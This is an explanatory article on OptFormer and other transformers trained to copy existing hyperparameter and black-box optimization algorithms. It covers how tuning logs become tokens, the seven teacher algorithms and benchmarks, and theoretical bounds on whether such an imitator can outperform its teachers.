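# Transformer optimizers trained to imitate existing optimization algorithms

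## Black-box optimization and the idea of copying an optimizer

Black-box optimization is the search for the best input to a function that one can evaluate but whose formula and gradients (the slopes that show which way the function increases) are unknown. Examples include a chemist adjusting a recipe after measuring the yield of each batch, and an engineer tuning a machine-learning model's hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. People have designed algorithms for such problems since at least the 1960s. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and Google Research instead trained OptFormer, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), to tune hyperparameters by predicting the next step in recorded runs of existing algorithms. Whether a model built this way can ever beat the algorithms it copied depends on how those algorithms choose their steps and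 on how one measures performance.

### A small tuning problem

*Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OptFormer, includes the log of a toy tuning job. The job tunes two settings for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. One is the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the network's weights, which may lie anywhere from 0.000001 to 0.01. The other is the rule for taking those steps, either SGD or Adam. The first trial used SGD with a learning rate of about 0.0021 and reached 69.5% accuracy. The second used Adam with a learning rate of about 0.00038 and reached 71.6%.

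(The vocabulary is unfortunate here, because machine-learning people call SGD and Adam "optimizers" too. Those rules work inside a single training run and do use gradients. From here on, an optimizer is the outer algorithm that picks the settings.)

The third trial is hard to choose because no formula connects the settings to the accuracy, there is no gradient to follow between "SGD" and "Adam", and each trial requires a complete training run. These conditions are common. In Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), the typical black-box problem allows a few hundred evaluations at most, often because each one takes hours.

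All black-box optimizers run the same loop, which Song, Tian and colleagues (2024) write out in *Position*: propose an input given the history so far, measure its value, append both to the history, and repeat. A trial is one proposed input with its measured value, and a trajectory is the ordered list of trials from one run. An optimizer is then a rule that turns a history into a next proposal. Most such rules involve some randomness, so one can write the rule as π(x | h), the probability of proposing x after the history h. This notation puts every search algorithm, however complicated, into a form that a neural network can learn to reproduce.

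The simplest rule is random search, which draws each proposal from the allowed range and ignores the history. Evolutionary search keeps a population of past trials and makes new proposals by altering or recombining the good ones. Chen and colleagues use a version called regularized evolution, which draws five members from a population of 25, changes one randomly chosen setting of the best of the five, and discards the oldest member when the new trial enters.

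### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization does far more calculation per proposal to save trials. It combines a probabilistic model of the unknown function with an acquisition function, a formula that scores candidate inputs by how useful each would be to try next. According to Frazier, the method became popular for tuning neural networks after *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012).

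The model is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. For any input x, it gives a normal distribution over the function's possible values there, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). A formula called a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs correlate, from near 1 for close neighbours to near 0 for distant points. For example, suppose the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 everywhere before the value f₁ is observed at one point. At a second point whose correlation with the first is k, the formulas in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) reduce to a mean of k·f₁ and a variance of 1 − k². With k = 0.9, the prediction stays close to f₁ and the variance falls to 0.19, while with k = 0.1, the observation has little effect and the variance is still 0.99.

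The most common acquisition function is expected improvement (EI). Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. Suppose one evaluation remains, and afterwards you must hand over the best input you have tried. Call the best value so far f⁺. Trying x gains f(x) − f⁺ if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. Since f(x) is unknown, take the average gain under the Gaussian process. Brochu and colleagues give the result as

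EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺)·Φ(Z) + σ(x)·φ(Z), with Z = (μ(x) − f⁺) / σ(x),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. Where σ(x) is zero, EI is zero.

In the classifier example, f⁺ is 0.716. Suppose the candidate is Adam with a learning rate of 0.0008, and the Gaussian process predicts a mean accuracy of 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.020 (invented but plausible figures). Then Z = −0.010 / 0.020 = −0.5, for which Φ is 0.309 and φ is 0.352. So EI = −0.010 × 0.309 + 0.020 × 0.352 = −0.00309 + 0.00704, or about 0.0040. The candidate probably won't beat the current best, but the average gain from trying it is still about 0.4 percentage points.

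A cautious candidate right beside the second trial has a predicted mean of 0.718 and a standard deviation of 0.002. It has an 84% chance of beating the current best, against 31% for the first candidate, but its EI is only about 0.0022, so EI selects the riskier point. Acquisition functions differ in how they balance exploration (trying what is uncertain) against exploitation (trying what already looks good). Probability of improvement, an older function, would select the cautious point. The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. Google's internal tuning service, Vizier, uses a multiple of 1.8 in its default algorithm, which here also selects the riskier point, at 0.742 against 0.722.

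None of these rules is the best possible one. Frazier points out that EI is optimal, under the model's assumptions, only when a single evaluation remains. When more remain, the best choice also depends on how the information from a trial would improve later ones, which is extremely hard to compute exactly. The Gaussian process may also fit the real function badly. Song and colleagues stress that most "black-box" algorithms depend heavily on hand-chosen assumptions about the function. Even a strong optimizer can therefore be improved on, so if copying an algorithm limited a transformer to that algorithm's performance, the limit would matter.

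### Keeping score

Regret is the gap between the best possible value and the value obtained. Brochu and colleagues define it per trial as f(x*) − f(x), where x* is the true optimum, and sum it over a run to get cumulative regret. The other common measure is the best-so-far score, the highest value found up to a given trial. Because functions have different scales, Chen and colleagues normalize the best-so-far score by subtracting the median value of randomly chosen inputs and dividing by the distance from that median to the best known value. A score of 0 matches a typical random guess, and a score of 1 matches the best known result.

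The table shows both measures for the toy job, with a made-up third trial, an assumed optimum of 0.750 and an assumed random median of 0.600.

| Trial | Settings | Accuracy | Regret | Best so far | Normalized best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SGD, 0.0021 | 0.695 | 0.055 | 0.695 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Adam, 0.00038 | 0.716 | 0.034 | 0.716 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Adam, 0.0050 | 0.660 | 0.090 | 0.716 | 0.77 |

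The third trial was a bad guess that accounts for half of the cumulative regret of 0.179 but leaves the best-so-far score unchanged. For hyperparameter tuning, the best-so-far score is usually the sensible measure, since the engineer keeps only the best model. But the two measures can rank a pair of optimizers differently, and a model that learned from one measure may look worse on the other.

### Two test suites

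Papers in this literature often use two collections of test problems. The first, BBOB ("black-box optimization benchmarking"), consists of 24 synthetic functions, which *Function definitions* (Finck, Hansen and colleagues, 2009) sorts into five groups by the difficulty they pose. The sphere function is a plain bowl that shows how fast an algorithm converges on an easy problem. The ellipsoidal function is a stretched bowl, whose value changes much faster in some directions than in others. The Rastrigin function has roughly 10^D local optima in D dimensions. The Lunacek function has two large funnels, and the one without the global optimum covers about 70% of the search space.

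The test functions' formulas are public, but the algorithm under test receives only function values. Hansen and colleagues, whose platform *COCO* (2016) runs the suite, randomly shift and rotate the functions so that no algorithm can exploit regularities such as an optimum that is always at zero. They measure how many evaluations an algorithm needs to reach a target value. Chen and colleagues instead compare the best value found within 100 trials.

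HPO-B is closer to practical hyperparameter tuning. Pineda Arango, Wistuba and colleagues (2021) built it from 6.4 million evaluations that users of OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments, had already recorded across 176 search spaces and 196 datasets. Each search space is the set of hyperparameters of one learning algorithm, and each task pairs a search space with a dataset. Nearly all the evaluations are in a few popular spaces, so most studies use a reduced version with 16 of them, each having 2 to 18 hyperparameters. The standard score is the normalized regret of the best configuration found so far, which is 0 for the best known configuration and 1 for the worst.

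The recorded results cover only the settings that somebody tried. Pineda Arango and colleagues therefore fitted a regression model to each task, so optimizers that propose arbitrary values can query it instead of training anything. This makes experiments fast enough to repeat thousands of times. But the scores measure performance on an approximation of the tuning problem, and the approximation is probably least accurate far from the recorded settings.

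Good results on one benchmark suite are weak evidence of good results on another. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) give the example of CQR in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. This variant of Bayesian optimization is competitive on tuning benchmarks but performs poorly on continuous synthetic functions. They attribute this to people designing such methods by hand, through trial and error, for one class of problem at a time.

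### Logged runs as training data

Every tuning job produces a log. According to Google's announcement of OptFormer (Chen and Song, 2022), people had used Vizier more than 10 million times over five years, and the service stored the trajectories. Imitation, also called behaviour cloning, treats such logs as data for supervised learning. The input is the history up to some trial, and the label is the next proposal made by the existing algorithm that produced the log, called the teacher. The three-trial run above yields three examples: an empty history with the label "SGD, 0.0021", a history of one trial with the label "Adam, 0.00038", and a history of two trials with the label "Adam, 0.0050".

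Training makes the recorded proposals as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log p(x | h), where p(x | h) is the probability that the model gives to the teacher's actual proposal x after the history h. This loss rewards matching the teacher's odds. Suppose that after a certain history the teacher proposes Adam 80% of the time and SGD 20% of the time. A model that matches those odds has an average loss of about 0.50 on this choice, while a model that puts 95% on Adam has a loss of about 0.64, even if Adam is always the better choice. The history includes the measured accuracies, so the model can react to them as the teacher did, but the bad third proposal in the log counts as a label just as much as the good second one.

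Sampling proposals directly from the trained model gives what one may call the imitated policy. Its fidelity is how closely its proposals and results match the teacher's. Many of these models also learn to predict the measured value of each trial, but the imitated policy does not use these predictions.

The alternative to imitation is to train on reward. The model proposes points on practice functions, receives a score for the results, and is updated to raise that score. The updates usually come from reinforcement learning, though the recurrent networks that researchers trained as optimizers in 2017 used gradient descent. The objective doesn't involve a teacher, so it doesn't favor matching a teacher's performance over exceeding it. However, the practice functions must be quick to evaluate, because training queries them many times. Imitation can use logs of jobs that took hours per trial,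 because those trials have already been run.

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a cloned policy "can only perform as well as the original policy" at best. Klein and colleagues also train on logged runs by predicting the next piece of the record, but they say such models have the potential to outperform methods designed by hand. The first position is the teacher bound, the claim that a model trained only to imitate performs no better than its teachers. With one teacher and a perfect copy, it is hard to see how the bound could fail. But the copies are imperfect, and there are several teachers with different strengths, seven in one case and six in the other. A model could propose as CQR does on tuning tasks and as some better-suited teacher does on synthetic functions. It could then beat both teachers on average over the two kinds of problem without making one original proposal. Whether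 copying keeps a model at or below the level of what it copied therefore depends on which teacher it is compared with, and on which problems.

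## How OptFormer learns from tuning logs

OptFormer can imitate any of seven optimizers, and a short piece of text in its input selects which one. Chen and colleagues made this possible by converting each tuning job into a single string, with the algorithm's name near the front when they had it, and training a fairly ordinary language model on about 21 million of these strings. Google uses the term "study" for one complete job, which includes the problem description and its trajectory.

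### Turning a study into tokens

Most earlier methods that learned from past tuning jobs required every job to have the same hyperparameters, because they stored each configuration as a fixed-length list of numbers. Google's logs come from teams that tune vision models, speech systems and robots with different hyperparameters, so these methods can use only a small part of the logs. OptFormer represents the jobs as text, which can vary in length and include names as well as numbers.

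The string starts with the metadata, meaning what one can write down before the first trial. For the toy job, these are the title ("convnet on cifar10"), the metric (accuracy), the goal (maximize), the algorithm (random search), and an entry for each hyperparameter with its name, type and allowed values. The learning rate's entry also marks its scale as logarithmic. Chen and colleagues strip out redundant words and punctuation and give each recurring keyword a token of its own. (Tokens are the units a language model works with, usually words or pieces of words. The tokenizer splits "cifar", for instance, into "ci" and "far".)

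The trials come next, without any names. Each trial lists only its values, in the same order as the hyperparameters in the metadata. Every number becomes one of 1,000 levels:

level = int[1000 · (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)]

For the learning rate, x_min and x_max are the ends of the search range, and the logarithmic scale means that the formula applies to the exponents. The first trial's rate of 0.0021 is about 10^−2.673, in a range from 10^−6 to 10^−2. It lies (−2.673 + 6)/4 = 0.8318 of the way up, which gives level 831. The second trial's rate gives 645. For a choice between named options, the token is the option's position in the list, so SGD is 0 and Adam is 1. Accuracy has no search range, so the lowest and highest values in the study serve as the ends. The 69.5% becomes 0 and the 71.6% becomes 999 (the formula gives 1000, one past the top level). With an asterisk between settings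 and result and a bar between trials, the history is

`831 0 * 0 | 645 1 * 999`

The rounding loses little precision, since neighbouring levels of the learning rate differ by about 0.9%. With 100 trials, a naive conversion of this study to text takes 8,221 tokens, which can overload a GPU's memory, while the compressed format takes 584. Each trial needs five tokens (two settings, one result and two separators), so about 500 of the 584 tokens record the trials and the rest are metadata.

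The accuracy tokens are relative, and they can change as a run goes on. Add the made-up third trial, Adam at 0.0050 with an accuracy of 66.0%, and the history becomes

`831 0 * 617 | 645 1 * 999 | 924 1 * 0`

The first result's token has moved from 0 to 617, although the result itself has not changed. In a finished log, even this token depends on results that were not available when the second trial began. In live use, the range comes only from the trials so far, so early histories look different from those in the training data. Klein and colleagues reuse most of this format, without the task names, for BBO-Pile, their public collection of runs. They cut some logs short before normalizing them to reduce the mismatch. During training, Chen and colleagues instead squeeze each study's results into a randomly placed band that covers at least 30% of the scale. In live use the band always runs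 from 200 to 800, so the toy history would enter the model as `831 0 * 200 | 645 1 * 800`. The levels above 800 leave room for predicting a result better than any so far.

The format also assumes that every trial has the same list of settings. A momentum value that applies only under SGD doesn't fit, though Chen and colleagues suggest that the metadata could describe such conditions.

### What the training rewards

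Training raises the following total, summed over all studies:

L(θ) = Σₙ wₙ · log P_θ(hₙ | m, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁)

Here m is the metadata, hₙ is the n-th token of the history, and θ stands for the network's weights. The factor wₙ is 0 for the asterisks and bars and 1 for every other token. In the two-trial history, six of the nine tokens have wₙ = 1: 831, 0 and 0 from the first trial, and 645, 1 and 999 from the second. Masking the separators loses no information, because their positions follow from the number of hyperparameters.

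Four of the six tokens are settings, and for them L is the negative of the imitation loss. The other two are results, so training also teaches the network to predict how a trial will score. Chen and colleagues later use those predictions to rank candidate proposals.

L rises with how predictable a teacher is and how closely the network matches it. No term in L depends on whether a result was good. Random search and grid search, two weak teachers, show how this works. Suppose random search spreads its learning rates evenly over the 1,000 levels and picks SGD or Adam with equal odds. Its draws can't be predicted, so even a perfect copy averages only log(1/1000) + log(1/2), about −7.6 per proposal. Grid search works through a fixed list of points, so once a few trials have shown the pattern, a good copy can predict each proposal almost with certainty and score close to 0.

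The network is a transformer with 250 million parameters, based on the T5 design. Its encoder processes the metadata, and its decoder processes the history, predicting each token from the encoder's output and the tokens before it. Training ran for up to a million steps, with 256 studies per step, on a 4-by-4 slice of Google's TPU v3 chips, and ended early if the loss on held-out studies stopped improving.

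Besides rescaling the results, Chen and colleagues reduce overfitting by shuffling the order of the hyperparameters in the training studies and randomly dropping text and value ranges from the metadata. Dropping metadata probably made the imitated policy less dependent on descriptions. When they removed all descriptive text and value ranges at test time, leaving little more than parameter types and the algorithm's name, the policy tuned HPO-B tasks about as well as before. The model seems to rely mainly on the numbers and the algorithm's name, at least when choosing proposals.

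### Drawing a proposal

To continue the toy run, one gives the network the metadata and the history and samples the next token, which is the learning rate's level. The network's vocabulary has about 33,000 tokens, so the program first discards all of them except the 1,000 valid levels. The sampled level then joins the input, and the network gives the odds of SGD and Adam. For a proposal with D settings, the probability of the whole is the product

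π(x | m, h) = p(x₁ | m, h) · p(x₂ | m, h, x₁) · … · p(x_D | m, h, x₁, …, x_D₋₁)

Hill climbing shows why each draw must depend on the earlier ones. This teacher takes the best trial so far and redraws one randomly chosen setting. After the toy history, the best trial is Adam at level 645. Half the time the teacher keeps Adam and redraws the learning rate, and half the time it keeps the rate and redraws the choice between SGD and Adam. It therefore proposes SGD a quarter of the time and a new learning rate about half the time, but never both. A model that drew the two settings independently with these frequencies would combine SGD with a new rate in about one in eight proposals. OptFormer can avoid this mistake because, after drawing a new rate, it can put all its probability on Adam.

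Each level stands for a small slice of the range, and the program draws a value uniformly from that slice. For example, level 831 covers learning rates from about 0.00211 to 0.00213. Chen and colleagues always sample proposals at temperature 1, so they use the network's probabilities unchanged.

If the program stores its intermediate results, the computation needed for each proposal grows linearly with the number of trials. After t trials the history has about (D + 3)t tokens, and computing each of the D new tokens involves every earlier token once, so Chen and colleagues put the total on the order of D²t. A Gaussian process uses a matrix with a row and a column for every trial, and solving with that matrix takes computation that grows as t³. Going from 100 trials to 1,000 multiplies the transformer's computation by about 10 and the Gaussian process's by about 1,000.

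The comparison makes the transformer look slightly better than it is. A new best or worst result changes the normalization, which changes the earlier accuracy tokens, so the stored results can't be used for that step. The growth rates also leave out the much larger fixed amount of computation needed to run a big network. Still, Klein and colleagues measured about half a second per proposal with an 80-million-parameter model on a fast GPU. The time stayed constant over the run and was about half of what the original CQR took on a CPU.

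Memory is a tighter limit, since a transformer's memory use grows with the square of the sequence length. During training the decoder takes 1,024 tokens, enough for 204 trials of the toy problem but only 48 trials of a problem with 18 hyperparameters. A run of 100 trials takes more than 1,024 tokens for about half of the HPO-B test functions, so the model has to continue past the length it trained on.

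### The logs and the seven teachers

Vizier's database contains more than 16 million studies, according to Chen and Song, and the training set includes about 750,000 of them. These average about 300 trials each. Some users ran more than 10,000 trials, so the researchers kept only the first 300 from any study. They also removed usernames and trained only on studies from before February 2020, so that they could test on studies by users who joined later. Non-adaptive, evolutionary and Bayesian algorithms produced the logs, but the database doesn't hold enough information to identify the algorithm behind each study.

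Chen and colleagues therefore generated two more datasets with algorithms they chose. For HPO-B, they produced 10 million studies of 120 trials each on 1,730 training tasks. If they spread the studies evenly, each algorithm ran about 800 times on each task. For BBOB, they produced another 10 million studies of 300 trials each. They varied the synthetic functions by using 1 to 20 dimensions, random rotations and shifts, and ten kinds of noise, and by restricting some inputs to a handful of values. They kept one function from each of BBOB's five groups out of training. The generated studies outnumber the real ones by more than 26 to 1.

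The same seven teachers produced both generated sets.

| Teacher | How it picks the next trial |
|---|---|
| Grid search | Takes the next point on a fixed grid, with 100 values for each continuous setting |
| Shuffled grid search | Picks a random point on the same grid that it has not yet tried |
| Random search | Draws a random point from the allowed range |
| Regularized evolution | Redraws one setting of the best of five random members of its population |
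| Hill climbing | Redraws one setting of the best trial so far |
| Eagle Strategy | Moves a population of points toward better points and away from worse ones, with some random jitter |
| Vizier | Fits a Gaussian process and picks the point with the highest upper confidence bound, staying near earlier trials |

Grid search, shuffled grid search and random search ignore the measured results, and plain grid search can perform very badly. It orders the settings alphabetically by name and varies the last one fastest. On the toy problem, it would try the lowest learning rate with SGD and then with Adam before moving up one step. After 100 trials, it would still be at a learning rate of about 0.0001, below both rates in the log. It does even worse with several continuous settings, because 120 trials are barely enough to run through the values of the last one.

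Vizier is the strongest and most complicated of the seven. Chen and colleagues got the details of the version they copied from the algorithm's developers, and *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasons behind a later version of the same design. The first trial goes to the centre of the search space, because users tend to choose ranges that contain the optimum. After that, Vizier picks points by their upper confidence bound, which is the predicted mean plus 1.8 standard deviations. On its own, such a large multiple would send many early trials to the corners of the space, where predictions are most uncertain because they are far from any data. To prevent this, Vizier allows only points within a certain distance of an earlier trial, a limit known as a trust region. The distance starts at 0.2 of each numeric setting's range and grows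 as the run continues.

In the toy run, the two learning rates are 0.831 and 0.645 of the way up the range. With the starting distance, Vizier could next propose either SGD or Adam with any rate from 0.445 to the top of the range, or about 0.00006 to 0.01. It searches that region for the highest score using a variant of Eagle Strategy, another of the algorithms OptFormer learns to imitate.

The log contains the chosen point and the measured result, but not the Gaussian process's means and standard deviations, the scores of the rejected candidates or the size of the trust region. OptFormer has to produce similar choices from the history alone, using whatever internal calculation it learned in training.

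OptFormer also doesn't change when the Vizier algorithm it imitates is updated. Song and colleagues write that the algorithm has improved considerably over the years. *Supported Algorithms*, a page in the documentation for the open-source version, OSS Vizier, first lists a variant that adds pure exploration, which helps when several trials run at once. OptFormer was trained on one trial at a time, so it saw no examples of that situation. It would need new logs and more training to match a newer Vizier.

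### Choosing a teacher by name

The training objective conditions every probability on the metadata, which in the generated studies include the name of the algorithm being imitated, so the network can learn a different rule for each name. After training, a user can choose which algorithm to imitate by changing that name, for example to "Regularized Evolution", as Chen and Song suggest. OptFormer imitates most of the algorithms closely and Vizier a little less so. Chen and colleagues used Vizier's name in their main tuning tests because it performed best of the seven.

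Google's own logs don't name the algorithm behind each study, so OptFormer is trained to treat those studies as the work of a single algorithm that mixes others at random. Suppose that half of the logs come from hill climbing and half from random search, all unlabeled, and that the history consists of one trial, SGD at level 831. Hill climbing would propose SGD again 75% of the time, and random search 50% of the time. One trial isn't enough to tell which algorithm produced the log, so the model that minimizes the loss proposes SGD 62.5% of the time, which matches neither algorithm.

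Now add the second trial of the toy log, Adam at level 645. Both settings have changed, which hill climbing never does, so from this point on the best prediction is pure random search. In general the unnamed copy follows

π(x | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) · πₖ(x | h)

where πₖ is teacher k's rule and P(k | h) is the probability that teacher k produced the history h. The model's own proposals enter the history too. In this example, a single early draw that changes both settings would turn the rest of the run into random search, and a user who wanted hill climbing would have no way to ask for it.

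Song, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced In-Context Black-Box Optimization*, make a similar point about larger mixtures. They argue that plain imitation of logs that don't name their algorithm tends toward the teachers' average behaviour, so poor teachers such as random search make the imitator worse. They don't think naming the algorithms solves this, because the user then has to know which one suits the task, and someone with a new tuning problem often doesn't.

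In OptFormer's training data, only the HPO-B and BBOB studies include the name of the algorithm being imitated, not Google's own tuning studies. When Chen and colleagues entered Vizier's name for a real Google tuning task, the model therefore had to apply behaviour it had learned to associate with that name from those benchmark studies.

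## What theory says about an imitator and its teachers

Chen and colleagues state the teacher bound in one sentence, without a proof, just before they describe ways to improve on the cloned policy. The idea is common in the field. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, says that researchers generally do not intend an imitator to outperform its expert, but a trained model can do better or worse than intended. The sentence about OptFormer could also mean at least four things.

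| Claim | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Same runs | The model produces some runs more often, or less often, than its teachers do |
| No better on average | The model's mean score over all tasks is higher than that of the best single teacher |
| No better on any task | The model's mean score on some task is higher than that of the best teacher for that task |
| Nothing new | After some history, the model makes a proposal that no teacher would make |

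### A perfect copy

All four claims hold for a perfect copy of one teacher. Suppose that the model gives every proposal exactly the teacher's probability after every history. On a function f, the probability of a whole run of T trials is a product:

P(run | f) = π(x₁ | h₀) · p_f(y₁ | x₁) · π(x₂ | h₁) · p_f(y₂ | x₂) · … · π(x_T | h_T₋₁) · p_f(y_T | x_T)

Here hₜ is the history after t trials, and p_f(y | x) is the probability that the function returns y at x. The function responds the same way whoever proposes x, so replacing the teacher's π with the model's identical π leaves the product unchanged. Every run is therefore as likely under the model as under the teacher, and any score that depends only on the run, such as cumulative regret or the best value found, has the same average for both. The model can still beat the teacher in a particular pair of runs, but the teacher beats the model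 equally often.

The argument extends to several teachers whose names are missing from the logs. Let teacher k produce a share wₖ of the runs, whatever the task. The perfect copy then mixes the teachers' rules, weighting each by the probability P(k | h) that it produced the history. When one multiplies these mixed probabilities over a whole run, the weights combine into

Σₖ wₖ · πₖ(x₁ | h₀) · πₖ(x₂ | h₁) · … · πₖ(x_T | h_T₋₁)

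which is the probability of the same proposals if one teacher, picked at random before the run, makes all of them. For example, suppose that one teacher always proposes SGD, another always proposes Adam, and each produced half of the logs. The copy's first proposal is a coin flip. If it comes up SGD, the history identifies the SGD teacher, and the copy proposes SGD for the rest of the run.

The copy's expected score on each task is therefore the average of the teachers' scores on that task, weighted by their shares. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the copy can't beat the best teacher for a task or the best single teacher overall. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for single decisions. If an expert chosen uniformly at random labels each training example, at least one expert scores at least as high as the exact imitator.

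The "nothing new" claim is much weaker than it sounds, because random search can propose any point in the allowed range. A copy of random search could therefore find the optimum on its first trial without contradicting the claim. The claim is also strictly false for a real network, which gives at least a tiny probability to each of the 1,000 valid levels. Grid search uses only 100 values per continuous setting, so a copy of it will occasionally propose a point off the grid.

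### Two teachers with different strengths

The averaging argument assumes that each teacher's share of the logs is the same on every task, which is false if people chose their algorithms sensibly. Suppose half of all tasks have smooth functions and half have rugged ones, and each of two teachers specializes in one type. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the task description shows which type the function is.

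| Optimizer | Smooth tasks | Rugged tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth-function specialist | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Rugged-function specialist | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Perfect copy, logs with teachers assigned at random | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Perfect copy, logs with the right specialist 80% of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Perfect copy, logs with the right specialist every time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

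The model in the last row averages 0.9, while neither teacher averages more than 0.7. Every run it produces is one that a teacher would have produced, and on each type of task it only ties with the right specialist. So the "no better on average" claim is false, while the other three hold. The 80% row is a weighted average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. With two specialists, a copy that chooses the right one more than half the time does better on average than either of them.

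The extra 0.2 comes from the knowledge of whoever matched the algorithms to the tasks, which the model learns in training along with the algorithms. Zhang and colleagues leave open the possibility that an imitator can beat its best expert when some experts are more likely than others to label a given input. OptFormer's generated studies probably contain little such knowledge, because the same seven algorithms ran on all the benchmark tasks. Google's own logs may contain more if its engineers tended to pick suitable algorithms, but those logs don't name the algorithm.

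The model's input also has to indicate why a specialist was chosen. Suppose the engineers always picked the right specialist but the logs leave out the task descriptions. If both specialists begin at the centre of the search space, the first result may show whether the function is smooth or rugged, and the model can continue as the right specialist from the second trial. If they begin differently, the model has to guess, and half of its runs start with the wrong specialist's first trial. Those runs produce histories that appear nowhere in the logs, so the training data don't determine what the model does next.

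*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes a similar inference in algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer on the histories of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In that account, the trained model infers the task from the history and then acts as the source algorithm would on that task. With a single source algorithm, inferring the task doesn't change what a perfect copy does, because the source algorithm's choices depend only on the history. It can change what the copy does when different tasks had different source algorithms.

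An imitator can also beat every teacher on some tasks while doing no better than them on average. An imitator that scored 0.95 on smooth tasks and 0.3 on rugged ones would beat every teacher on the smooth tasks, but its average of 0.625 would be lower than either specialist's.

### Copies with small errors

Real models copy imperfectly, but there is a limit to how much this can change the mean score. Suppose again that the score of a run lies between 0 and 1. The difference between the model's mean score and the teacher's is at most the total variation distance between their distributions of runs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of runs. If those probabilities never differ by more than 0.1, the mean scores are within 0.1 of each other. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025)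 uses a bound of the same form with the Hellinger distance, a related measure.

The training loss limits this distance. The excess log-loss is whatever the model loses beyond the unavoidable loss of a perfect copy:

excess = average over the teacher's runs of Σₜ log [ π(xₜ | hₜ₋₁) / p(xₜ | hₜ₋₁) ]

where π is the teacher's probability and p the model's. The function's responses cancel out, so this sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of runs. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then gives

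|mean score of model − mean score of teacher| ≤ √(excess / 2)

An excess of 0.02 nats per run (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms) gives √0.01 = 0.1.

This is a demanding standard. In a run of 100 trials, a total excess of 0.02 nats allows an average of only 0.0002 nats per proposal, whereas a perfect copy of random search on the toy problem has an unavoidable loss of about 7.6 nats per proposal. An excess of 0.01 nats per proposal adds up to 1 nat over the run, which raises the bound to 0.71. At 2 nats per run, the bound reaches 1, the full range of the score, and no longer limits anything.

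The bound also applies in both directions, so an imperfect copy may be better than its teacher. For example, if Adam scores 1 and SGD scores 0, the teacher that proposes Adam 80% of the time and SGD 20% of the time scores 0.8 on average, while a copy that always proposes Adam scores 1.

| Optimizer | Probability of Adam | Excess log-loss | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80% | 0 | 0.80 |
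| Copy that leans toward Adam | 95% | 0.140 | 0.95 |
| Copy that leans toward SGD | 60% | 0.092 | 0.60 |

Training selects the copy that leans toward SGD because its probabilities are closer to the teacher's, even though it scores much lower. Random deviations from a good optimizer will probably lower the score more often than they raise it, while deviations from a poor one do less harm.

The excess is an average over tasks like those in the training data, so it can be small even if the model imitates its teacher poorly on a few of them. A model with an average excess of 0.02 nats could copy its teacher perfectly on 99% of runs and have an excess of 2 nats on the remaining 1%. On a test set drawn only from that 1%, the bound would again cover the full range of the score.

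### Errors that build up over a run

An imitator's early error changes the history that its later proposals depend on, so errors can compound, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the imitator disagrees with the teacher with probability ε per step, measured on histories that the teacher produced, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the imitator's total cost is at most T²ε higher than the teacher's.

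The bound is quadratic in T because it multiplies two quantities that both grow with T. The chance that the copy has already made an error by step t is at most tε. After that first error, the copy may face histories that never occurred in training, and it could incur the full cost at every remaining step. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound on the extra cost is 10 out of a possible 100. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be about 0.1. Ross and colleagues note that the extra cost does grow quadratically in some problems, so improving the bound requires further assumptions.

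Mistakes probably do less harm in black-box optimization than in the worst case. A bad trial wastes one evaluation, but it can't lower the best value found so far, and a good optimizer can ignore it afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss grows only in proportion to T when the teacher could recover quickly from any mistake, provided the copy also has a low error rate on the histories it generates itself. OptFormer's rescaling of results complicates this, because a single terrible proposal can change the values the network receives for the whole history.

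Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The copy makes its own runs, the teacher labels each step with what it would have done, and the labelled steps are added to the training data. This can be slow and expensive with human teachers. It should be easier with optimizers, since one can run most of the seven teachers on any history. It isn't possible for Google's own logs, because the algorithm that produced them is unknown.

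Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that ordinary cloning with log-loss is better than the older analysis suggests. For a deterministic teacher, meaning one that always makes the same proposal after the same history, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

mean score of teacher − mean score of copy ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of training runs, R is the range of the total score, and |Π| is the number of different policies that the network could represent. The length of the run doesn't appear.

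Their proof considers whole runs. A deterministic teacher and its copy produce identical runs until the copy first departs from the teacher. The chance that the copy ever departs is therefore the same whether it is measured on the teacher's runs, which training uses, or on the copy's own. The older analysis loses this information because it bounds the error rate per step and then multiplies it by the number of steps.

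The result holds even if the teacher is poor, but it assumes that the network can represent the teacher exactly and uses the same weights at every step, as transformers do. It also assumes that the total score has a fixed range. A best-so-far score between 0 and 1 meets this condition however long the run is, but cumulative regret doesn't, because its range grows with every trial.

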